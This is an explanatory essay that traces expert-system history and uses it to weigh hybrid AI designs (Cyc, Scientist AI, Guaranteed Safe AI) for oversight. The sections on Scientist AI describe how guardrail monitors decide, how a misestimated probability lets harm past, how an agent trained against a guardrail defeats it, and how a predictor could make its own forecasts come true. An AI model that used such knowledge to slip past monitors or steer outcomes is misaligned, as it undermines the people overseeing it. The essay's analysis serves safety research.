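# What expert systems teach about overseeing AI: explanation, uncertainty and the case for hybrid systems

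## What expert systems were and what overseeing an AI requires

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying human knowledge stored in it explicitly, usually as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Researchers began building these programs in the mid-1960s for tasks such as identifying molecules, choosing antibiotics and looking for ore. Companies invested heavily in them in the 1980s, but the commercial market collapsed around 1990.

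The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, which store what they have learned from data in a very large number of weights. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls these weights difficult, if not impossible, for humans to examine. A rule in an expert system, by contrast, is a sentence that a doctor or an engineer can read. This difference is one reason to consider hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, probabilities or formal checks. People disagree about whether hybrids would make AI easier to oversee. The history of expert systems is relevant because their builders spent about two decades storing knowledge explicitly and recorded much of what went wrong.

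### The knowledge base and the program that reasons with it

The best documented expert system is MYCIN, which a group of physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began building in 1972 to advise doctors on bacterial infections. The group reviewed a decade of work on it in Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984). The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system as one that aims to solve complex problems as well as an expert, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily.

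MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base held facts and rules about infections and drugs. The inference engine, a separate program, used them to draw conclusions about a patient. Because the medical knowledge was separate from the engine, the group could reuse the engine, which they named EMYCIN, with rules from other fields. One result was PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests with only 55 rules.

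A typical MYCIN rule, RULE036, comes to this in plain English:

> If an organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

"Gram-negative" is one of the two possible results of a standard laboratory stain. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that MYCIN used to represent how far evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. The rule was written in the programming language LISP, but because all the rules followed a uniform pattern, the program could translate them into English and sort them by the facts they used.

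Van Melle reports in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. It could name 120 organisms. Rules connected 25 of these directly to evidence, and the program identified the others through tables or links to the patient's earlier cultures.

### Backward chaining through three rules

MYCIN reasoned from a question back to the evidence, a procedure called backward chaining. To establish some statement E, the engine collected the rules that conclude E and checked their conditions. If it had no value yet for one of the conditions, that condition became the new goal, and the engine collected the rules that conclude it. The search stopped at facts already on record or at questions for the doctor. Van Melle prints part of a consultation in which three rules link up in this way:

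1. The goal is to find out which organisms require treatment. RULE090 concludes that an organism does if MYCIN has identified the infection and the organism, and if this occurrence of the organism goes with significant disease. The program has an identity to work with, though only from a rule that pointed to a group A streptococcus with a certainty factor of 0.29. It has no value for significant disease, which becomes the goal.
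2. RULE032 gives strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease if the culture came from a normally sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant, that is, a stray microbe that entered the sample during collection or in the laboratory. The source was sterile. The goal is now to find out whether the organism is a contaminant.
3. RULE039 gives weak evidence (0.4) of contamination if the culture came from blood, the organism is gram-positive and someone added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to the culture. The record already contains the first two facts. For the penicillinase, MYCIN turns to the doctor.

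If the doctor answered yes, MYCIN counted it as weak evidence of contamination, and therefore against the disease and against treatment. If the answer was no, RULE039 had no effect and the engine went on to any other rules about contamination. If the doctor did not know, MYCIN ignored the rule. A doctor puzzled by the question could type WHY to have the program print the chain one rule at a time.

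The engine also skipped rules that could not succeed. In another consultation, a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. RULE033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, but only if it was round. MYCIN already had information that it was not, so it never tried the rule.

An engine can also use forward chaining, which starts from the data and applies whatever rules the data satisfy. This adds new data, which may satisfy further rules. The MYCIN group regarded the two lines of reasoning as logically equivalent. In the book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, the group says that backward chaining kept the program's requests for data focused and was simple enough to explain quickly to a specialist who had to write rules for the program.

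### Getting the rules out of the specialists

Much of the knowledge in these systems was not in any textbook. Builders got it by interviewing experts, and this work became known as knowledge engineering. The practice goes back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program for analysing molecules. Its team showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on the relevant laboratory method, who saw that it ran but could do little. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall in *DENDRAL* that the team then asked him what he knew about the problem that was missing from the program. Djerassi assigned members of his laboratory to the project, and one of them worked with a programmer almost daily.

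MYCIN's first rules came from two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, who stated them at meetings. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly turned them into a running prototype so the two could see the consequences of their rules. The group first considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked facts, but chose rules partly because Cohen and Axline could follow a chain of them and criticise it.

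*How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Thomas Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes the routine that later became standard. A knowledge engineer interviewed the expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the expert what needed to change. Van Melle reports that the wish to keep rules simple sometimes clashed with the complexity of medical decisions, and that experts new to the system often struggled with backward chaining. They soon learned to work with it, and some felt that writing rules had made their own views more consistent.

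### From DENDRAL to the collapse of the market

DENDRAL began in 1965. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a real scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and sorts the fragments by mass. Lederberg was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that no library on Earth listed. The DENDRAL team concentrated on detailed knowledge of chemistry, while most AI researchers at the time were looking for general methods of reasoning. Lindsay and colleagues credit the project with the first separate knowledge base. They leave open whether it was the first expert system, since Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems.

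MYCIN itself was never used on hospital wards. Its builders had planned to test it there but did not, and they retired its knowledge base in 1978. Studies had by then found its decisions excellent, but the builders stopped because they had learned unexpected lessons about bringing such a program into clinical practice.

PROSPECTOR, which SRI International in California started in the mid-1970s, helped geologists judge whether a site was worth exploring. It represented each type of ore deposit as a network of rules (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978, *PROSPECTOR*), and SRI credits it with predicting an unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State. *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation* (Gaschnig, 1980), a pilot study for the US Department of Energy, tested the program more systematically. It compared the program's scores for eight regions with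 those of Ruffin Rackley, the geologist who had designed its uranium model. On a scale from -5 to 5, the scores differed by 0.69 on average. Gaschnig had no objective measure of how well geologists perform, so the result shows that the program closely reproduced Rackley's judgement, but not how much uranium was in the ground.

R1, later known as XCON, was the system that persuaded industry. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose freely among hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind, and someone had to check that each order was complete and would fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on the problem in December 1978. R1 chained forward, using its rules at each step to determine what to do next, and rarely had to search among alternatives. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the prototype of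 April 1979 had about 250 rules and the version of that September had about 750. He was surprised that the special cases required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. DEC put R1 into regular use in January 1980, and later said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

A boom followed, and Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone. New companies sold "shells", which were inference engines with an empty knowledge base, and others sold workstations designed to run LISP. Neither business lasted, because customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their field, since filling the knowledge base was the main cost, and because cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the LISP workstations. Users also found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and gave unreliable results at the edge of what their rules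 covered. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, gives most weight to a shortage of skills, because companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, as DEC did for XCON. The decline began at the end of the 1980s. Rule processing survived as a feature of ordinary business software, including Oracle's databases, and AI returned to public attention in the 2010s with neural networks.

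### The four jobs of oversight

Oversight is people's ability to inspect a system, predict what it will do, notice its errors and correct them. Different people often do these four jobs, and a design that helps with one may not help with another.

Inspecting a system means finding out what it contains and what it did in a given case. A MYCIN user could ask what a urinary-tract procedure implied about an organism's identity, and the program would list the three rules that used this fact. PROSPECTOR also let people inspect its conclusions. When several geologists filled in its questionnaire for one region, Northwest Gillette, the scores ranged from 0.10 to more than 3.6, and Gaschnig could trace the gap to the sections of the model where their answers diverged.

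Predicting a system means saying in advance how it will behave on a new case. A specialist who adds a rule has to do this, at least roughly, and so does a hospital deciding which patients a program may advise on. Inspection helps only up to a point, because someone who can read each of 500 rules may still fail to foresee what they will produce together.

Noticing errors means recognising that a particular output is wrong, preferably before anyone acts on it. This requires some standard outside the system, and it can take a lot of time. Before DEC adopted R1, six experts checked the system's configurations for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, and found 12 mistakes.

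Correcting means changing the system so that the error does not come back, without causing new ones elsewhere. DEC's experts reported R1's mistakes after every ten orders. McDermott repaired the rules, an engineer repaired the descriptions of components, and R1 ran the failed orders again with the next ten. When an expert proposed a rule to fix an error in MYCIN, a tool checked that every condition of the rule held for the patient whose case had gone wrong, because a rule with an unmet condition could not have changed the outcome.

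Someone may be able to do one of these jobs but not another. A pharmacist can notice a dangerous prescription without access to the program that wrote it, and a programmer can read a rule without knowing enough medicine to see that it is false. The claim that a system is "easier to oversee" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies which job becomes easier, and for whom.

### Four kinds of hybrid

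Hybrid systems differ in where the neural network connects to the explicit part, and therefore in what people can inspect or correct. A patient with an infection, the kind of case MYCIN handled, can illustrate each type.

- A neural network supplies facts to an explicit model. The network examines a microscope image and reports that the organism is probably a gram-negative rod. Rules such as RULE036 take over from there.
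- A neural network writes the explicit model. A language model reads the medical literature and drafts a set of rules, or a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables and conditional probabilities that together define one joint probability distribution. A separate program then reasons with the draft.
- A neural network approximates probabilistic inference over explicit statements. The statements are in plain words, for example "the organism is a *Bacteroides*" or "the patient has had recent surgery". Computing the exact posterior of each one, meaning its probability after taking the evidence into account, can be too slow when there are many, so developers train a network to estimate it directly.
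- A formal checker tests a neural network's output. A language model proposes a drug and a dose, and a conventional program compares the proposal with written constraints, such as the patient's allergies and the highest dose that is safe for someone with weak kidneys. It blocks any prescription that violates one of them.

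## The case that explicit probabilistic knowledge makes AI easier to oversee

A language model that recommends an antibiotic can also give reasons, but a doctor who reads them cannot tell whether they influenced the recommendation. MYCIN's reasons came from the rules it had used. People who favour hybrids want a system whose reasons also come from what it used to reach its conclusion, but which keeps the range of a neural network. They argue that if a conclusion rests on readable statements, someone can check each statement and its source. If each statement also has a sound probability, that person knows how far to rely on it, and a program can block an action that is too likely to do harm.

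Three research proposals describe how this might work. Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus would pair a language model with a large hand-written knowledge base. Yoshua Bengio would train a neural network to estimate the probability of statements in plain language. A group led by David Dalrymple would require a mathematical proof of safety before an AI system acts.

### Pairing a language model with Cyc

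Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, object that developers train language models to produce plausible text, which need not be correct. They want the reasoning to come from Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge that the company Cycorp spent four decades writing in a logical language, CycL. Lenat founded the Cyc project, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist known for criticising purely neural AI.

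In their example, Cyc has to infer whether a parent who sees a daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has no record of the event, but it has general rules: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, and people are happy, and smile, when someone they love accomplishes something. The inference engine assumes that the parent is not smiling, applies the rules step by step, and reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the parent is smiling. The chain of steps is the explanation, and Cyc keeps the source of every fact and rule in it.

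All these rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc often finds arguments on both sides. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, one rule suggests that he speaks Spanish at home, while another suggests Basque, on the assumption that most people in Vitoria speak it. Cyc gives priority to the more specific rule and can display both arguments, so a reader can see which assumption to question.

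However, Cyc settles such conflicts with rules of preference and gives the reader no probability. This matters in long arguments, and Cyc can build ones with a hundred steps. If each step held in 99% of cases, independently of the others, the conclusion would hold in only about 37%. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge this danger and suggest being suspicious of a conclusion if hardly anything like it occurs in human writing, which a language model could help detect.

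They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs. Many concern competence, such as analogy, speed and command of language. Five bear most directly on oversight:

| Requirement | What the system must do | Job of oversight it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explanation | Recount the reasoning behind any answer, down to the source of each premise | Inspecting |
| 9. Defeasibility | Revise old conclusions when new information arrives and, in critical uses, tell people that it has withdrawn an answer | Correcting |
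| 10. Pro and con arguments | Set out the arguments for and against each possible answer | Noticing errors |
| 12. Meta-knowledge | Keep an accurate account of what it knows and how well it performs different tasks | Predicting |
| 13. Explicit ethics | Follow principles that everyone it affects can read | Inspecting and predicting |

In the combined system, the language model would help to fill the knowledge base by translating English sentences into CycL. Cyc would test whether it could already prove or disprove each statement, then repair the wording and assign the statement to a context, such as a period or a set of beliefs. Cyc can also translate its own assertions into rather stiff English, and Cycorp could use the resulting pairs of CycL and English to correct the model's translations. When Cycorp asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain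 date, the model wrote a formula that treated the date as the thing touching the object. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so this mistake is weak evidence about current models.

In the other direction, Cyc would generate statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as "people believe cats can breathe", and developers would train language models on millions or billions of them. Cyc would also draw further conclusions from a conversation, challenge the model's false claims and look for arguments to support its true ones.

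Cycorp tried something like this last use with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had found statistical links between mutations and diseases, but the links were extremely noisy. Cyc treated each link as a hypothesis and searched for a causal chain that could explain it. For example, a mutation might affect a nearby gene, then the gene's protein, then a chemical reaction, and so disturb the bones and cause early osteoporosis. That chain might also imply that the patient has slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. An explicit argument can thus help people notice errors, because they can test predictions that don't follow from the correlation alone. Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often these predictions held.

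Cyc's trace records the argument Cyc built for a claim, but not how the neural network or statistical program produced the claim in the first place. A doctor could audit the argument and still not know what in the input had led to the claim. Cyc's failure to find an argument is also weak evidence that a claim is false, because Cyc may only lack a rule or a suitable reasoning module. It relies on more than 1,100 of these specialised modules because its general theorem prover was so slow that over a million queries in a row timed out, and Lenat's team eventually switched the prover off.

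The labor required is another obstacle. The knowledge base took about 2,000 person-years, and Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done. Cycorp's staff also checked every assertion by hand before adding it, so although language models could now do much of the drafting, faster drafting would give the staff more to check.

### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, gives every statement a probability and doesn't depend on hand-written rules. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added formal definitions and a safety theorem. Bengio won the Turing Award in 2018 and is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. He launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers,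 according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* raises the concern that developers train current models first to imitate people and then to earn their approval, and that both steps can produce goals nobody chose. It proposes instead a neural network, the Predictor, that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In one example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

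Developers would first rewrite the training data, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. They would present direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as factual statements, and almost everything else as "communication acts", each with its source and date. For instance, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data would record that the Society stated this in 2025, without labeling the claim true or false.

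The Predictor then learns to explain why people said what they said. For any recorded claim X, the possible explanations must include "X is true", alongside others such as the speaker's motives. Whether X is true is a latent variable, which means the network has to infer it because nobody has observed it directly.

A calculation shows how this differs from counting opinions. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, and a certain kind of source makes the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. One report triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the probability to 25%. A second, independent report raises it to 50%. But if the second source copied the first, the probability should stay at 25%.

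Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objected that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed but said they still absorb biases that most people share. Wiblin also pointed out that the verified facts would come mainly from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences, while many important questions concern people and politics. Bengio expects the network to extend the factual way of speaking to these subjects, and to give uncertain answers if it has learned too little about them.

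Bengio and colleagues assume that the words keep their intended meaning there, and they propose to test this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They specify what contextualization must achieve but have not supplied an algorithm for it.

### What the Predictor estimates

The Predictor receives a query (x, y) and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of y given x. In MYCIN's field, y might be "the organism is a *Bacteroides*" and x the laboratory results. The target is the posterior:

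> Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the dataset of n records. The prior, P₀, is a starting distribution over possible causal models of the world. It might favour models with short descriptions. Training pushes the network towards this posterior, and the training objective reaches zero only if Q equals Pₙ for every query.

Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answer depends only on the data, the prior and the class of models, not on how the answer would affect the world. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is misleading.

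They also define overconfidence. With a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor is overconfident on a query if it gives more than 95% probability to a statement whose posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% to one whose posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, provided Q converges on the posterior for the questions people actually ask. They assume this convergence, so the proof doesn't show how well calibrated a real network would be.

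For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of them to reach its answer. A reader can inspect these statements much as a MYCIN user could inspect rules, and their probabilities affect the final number. However, the network can also answer directly, without intermediate statements. Even when it uses them, each probability comes from weights that people cannot read. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain knowledge that is never put into words.

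### Consequence invariance

Someone who can influence an event can act to make their predictions about it come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. If developers rewarded an AI when its predictions came true, it could learn to do something similar.

Consequence invariance means that training must not depend on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers. Developers may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed dataset, but not for bringing about some later result. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing among saved versions of the network by how well each did in use. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of an action, including the action of releasing its own answer. Developers may also add what they later observe to the dataset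 for a new training run.

The formal definition uses symmetry. If we swap possible futures that are equally likely under the prior and leave the past unchanged, each network has a counterpart under the swap. Training must treat the two networks alike, because any difference would amount to a preference for one future over another.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published prediction partly influences the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It can steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist in a real situation, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed.

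### One guardrail decision in numbers

The Predictor only supplies probabilities. Separate code, called the scaffold, controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm the designers have specified, once assuming the answer is released and once assuming it is not. The scaffold converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more.

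LawZero's example is a user who submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user receives that figure. LawZero leaves the other two numbers open, so suppose that the chance of harm without the answer is 1% and that α is 0.5:

- Log-odds of harm with the answer: ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85
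- Log-odds of harm without it: ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.60
- Increase: 3.75

The increase is well above 0.5, so the system returns "noprediction".

The result would change if harm were already likely. If the chance of harm were 29% even without the answer, the increase would be only about 0.05 and the scaffold would release the answer. The rule measures only the danger the answer adds, not the total danger. It also depends heavily on accurate estimates of small probabilities. If the Predictor wrongly put the chance of harm with the answer at 1.5% instead of 30%, and the chance without it were still 1%, the increase would be 0.41 and the scaffold would release the answer.

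The same method can screen another AI system's actions, a use LawZero promotes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The comparison then needs a safe default action, but doing nothing may be the more dangerous choice for a patient who urgently needs a drug. Bengio and colleagues say such cases require a separate analysis.

### What the safety theorem covers

Training never reaches the posterior exactly, and some imperfect Predictors would let serious harm past the guardrail. The theorem limits the probability that training produces one of these dangerous Predictors:

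> Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group randomly initialised networks by how far they are from the posterior on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also argue that C is small because consequence invariance removes any direct signal that would draw training towards harm.

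Bengio and colleagues offer the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Still, assuming independence is a poor way to predict how one network fails. A network that overlooks slow emotional manipulation in one conversation will probably overlook it in thousands, so a single blind spot could produce the whole pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues recognise a related problem, which is that their estimate of rarity can break down if harmful errors follow directions in which networks vary widely without much change in the training objective. They also say that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. A search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but it could not establish the claim by finding none.

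The wider argument needs further assumptions:

- The prior includes a correct causal model of the world.
- The data contain enough information, and nobody has selected them to steer the result.
- The designers have specified a suitable harm.
- A guardrail that used the exact posterior would itself be safe over a whole deployment. This does not follow from the rule for single answers, because many acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result.

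Even then, the theorem addresses only hidden goals that arise within the Predictor. It does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or agents that developers build on the Predictor.

The last exclusion affects the plan to use the Predictor as a guardrail around existing agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest between agent and guardrail is "hopeless", because an agent trained to defeat an imperfect guardrail will always find a way past it. He proposes training the two together and keeping the agent away from cases where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. LawZero could not do this with an agent that another company had already trained.

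### Objections about plans, experiments, cost and time

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the earlier version of the design, suggests that a harmless question could have a dangerous answer. For example, a request for a cure for cancer might produce a plan that includes building an AI agent to find one. The guardrail in the 2026 design could block such an answer only if the designers' definition of harm covered it and the Predictor detected the risk.

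The post also argues that a system that cannot act will fall behind systems that can, and that passive data cannot reveal the correct causal model without some causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually use causal language correctly. Bengio said in the interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. It could also help choose new experiments by estimating how much each would reveal. But a system that chooses and runs experiments is an agent, and the theorem doesn't extend to it.

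Cost is a more immediate difficulty. A monitor as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing required, though Bengio expects a specialised guardrail to need less. He estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has raised. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. LawZero therefore plans to train small models from scratch and fine-tune larger ones, to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. This comparison is hard to make because most of the open models LawZero tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, which Bengio takes as a sign that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

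The work may also come too late to influence the most capable systems. Wiblin said some researchers prefer to patch current models because patches that cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10% would achieve four times as much as a better design that removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should pursue both, and that even a 1% risk is unacceptable to him. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page presented its theory and an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances inside themselves, but no results from a trained Predictor, so the case for Scientist AI still rests on theory.

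### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more demanding approach that replaces estimates of harm with proofs. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

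Suppose an AI system sets the dose of an antibiotic. The world model could be a set of equations for how quickly patients clear the drug, given their weight and kidney function. The specification could require that the concentration in the blood stay below a toxic level with a probability of at least 99.9%. The verifier would have to prove this for every patient the equations describe. Overseers would examine the equations and the safety limit, and run a small program to check the proof, without needing to understand the neural network that chose the dose.

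However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equations. If a patient has a rare condition that slows the removal of the drug and the world model omits it, the dose may be toxic even though the proof is valid. The world model therefore needs expert scrutiny more than any other part, much as MYCIN's rules did.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took up the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as programme director. The programme aimed to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, and to show that an AI "gatekeeper" could use them to check other systems in practical settings. ARIA also supported the 2026 work by Bengio and colleagues.

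Bengio doubts that proofs of this kind can cover most of what people worry about. He told 80,000 Hours that they require a formula that gives 1 if a harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and that writing one is "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. Manipulation or a loss of political freedom cannot be written as a number the way a toxic concentration can. Scientist AI lets designers describe such harms in ordinary language, and the Predictor is supposed to account for every possible meaning of a description. However, the overseer then gets an estimated probability instead of a proof, and must find out whether to trust it.

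## The case that hybrids would repeat the failures of expert systems

Sceptics expect attempts to combine neural networks with explicit knowledge to fail as expert systems did. They make three independent claims. The first is that any system that knows as much as a modern language model will be too large for people to read, whatever its format. The second is that general learning methods with more computation eventually outperform structure built by hand. The third is that structure makes a system less capable, so developers will drop it or find ways around it.

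### Is the format hard to read, or the subject matter?

Sceptics argue that a neural network's weights are hard to understand mainly because of what they represent, while people who want an alternative usually blame the format, since nobody can read weights directly. A model trained on a large share of human writing has to represent everything people write about, including things that never happened or never could. Any other system that predicted this text equally well would have to contain about as much, so sceptics expect it to be just as hard to understand at first.

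Expert systems provide some support for this. MYCIN needed about 500 rules for one branch of medicine, and R1's knowledge tripled once McDermott added the special cases. At a minute per rule, one person could read all of MYCIN's rules in a long working day, but ten million statements would take more than 80 years of full-time work. Replacing weights with sentences therefore doesn't make a system of that size readable as a whole.

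Sceptics also argue that intelligence may require a very large number of simple, connected units. Distantly related animals became clever by adding neurons, and birds, which can't carry heavy heads, packed smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for translation, speech and images, and general-purpose networks overtook them within a few years. If all the real options are networks, today's are fairly convenient to study, because their calculations run in a fixed order and a researcher can read or change any number in them. In a brain, neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of a single connection is laborious.

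The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks, because evolution works by small changes and never selected for minds that anyone could interpret. The engineering record is stronger evidence, although it shows only which approach succeeded first.

The simplest reply from defenders of explicit structure is that readability comes in degrees. If two systems are equally able, the one with fewer parts whose meaning nobody knows leaves its overseers less to work out. A system can also be easy to correct even if it is too large to read in full. If a program with all the abilities of a language model were written as ordinary, well-commented code, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a routine that checks rhymes, and a giant list of facts, no one could read it all. But someone could find the line about penguins living in Antarctica and change "Antarctica" to "Canada", and penguins would start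 to appear in the program's poems about Canada.

But nobody knows how to write that program, and the new line about penguins might contradict many others. Cyc, XCON and INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, all had trouble keeping a large knowledge base consistent. Parts of neural networks can also be labelled and edited. Researchers have found single neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and have altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They could also send a maze-solving network to a different destination by changing one internal value, though in many mazes this worked for only about half of the locations. Most of the weights in large models remain unexplained.

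Another reply is that a system's goals should be separate from its beliefs. Some planning systems have one component that predicts what will happen and another that scores how good each outcome would be. In a network trained as a single piece, the two are mixed. When they are separate, an overseer knows where to look for a bad goal, even if both components are unreadable. An AI system that prescribes antibiotics might need an enormous model of drugs, microbes and patients, while its goals (cure the infection, avoid side effects, limit resistance) would fit on a page. Many people could accept an unreadable model of the world if they could check the goals.

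I think this is the best of the three replies, and both Bengio's and Dalrymple's designs depend on a version of it. But a goal such as "cure the infection" has to refer to something in the model of the world. If what counts as a cure in the model differs from what a doctor would call a cure, the page of goals will mislead its readers.

The third reply uses the sceptics' own successes as evidence against them. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks assume that training has produced procedures that people can describe more briefly than by listing the weights. If they are right, a readable version of the system exists, and in principle someone could have written it directly.

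Sceptics respond that a description can exist and still be practically impossible to find. Mathematicians can convert a common type of neural network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that gives exactly the same answers. The tree may be astronomically large, and a method that searched for trees from the start would probably never find it. Defenders object that the tree is a poor comparison, because interpretability researchers want the steps the network actually carries out. Training found those steps without any understanding of the problem, so designers who understood it might need less searching.

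Nobody has shown this for anything close to a modern language model. Still, the exchange suggests training a network first and then extracting the explicit model from it, which the builders of expert systems could not try.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) gives a more general reason to expect hand-built structure to fail. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win "by a large margin", because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. The knowledge helps for a while. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that use it for search or learning overtake the others. By then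 the built-in knowledge has stopped producing gains and may hinder further progress.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on "massive, deep search". Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. In the 1960s, the DENDRAL team had drawn the opposite lesson, that expert knowledge mattered more than search, and this was right for the computers of the time.

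The history of chess programs after 1997 helps show how far the lesson applies. For about two decades, the strongest programs combined search with hand-written rules for judging a position, such as how much a bishop is worth. Neural networks then replaced those rules, which expressed people's opinions about what makes a position good. The programs kept the rules of chess, which define the legal moves, and most kept an explicit search through possible moves.

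The same distinction applies to hybrids. MYCIN's figure of 0.6 for *Bacteroides* was a specialist's opinion, which a network with enough data could probably improve on. A hospital's ban on giving penicillin to patients with a recorded allergy is more like a rule of the game. The lesson is therefore a strong argument against Cyc's hand-written knowledge but a weak one against a formal checker.

Scientist AI would learn from data and should improve with more computation. However, its Explainer works through statements in plain language, which is a designer's idea of how reasoning ought to go. A network free to reason in its own way might do better with the same computing power.

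All of Sutton's examples also come from fields with a clear score, such as games won or words correctly transcribed. Oversight has no such score, and a system that performs better may be harder to inspect. Someone could fully accept the bitter lesson and still want structure for oversight, as long as the loss in performance was tolerable.

### The argument from lost capability

Sceptics expect competition to drive companies away from hybrid systems. If a structured system needs twice the computing power or can answer fewer questions, a company that removes the structure gains an advantage over one that keeps it. Customers in the 1980s readily abandoned LISP workstations, and even Cycorp gave up its general theorem prover to gain speed.

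Developers can also keep the structure while fewer and fewer decisions depend on it. If Scientist AI's direct answers were faster than those that go through intermediate statements, and about as accurate, users would come to prefer the direct answers, even though the readable statements would still be available.
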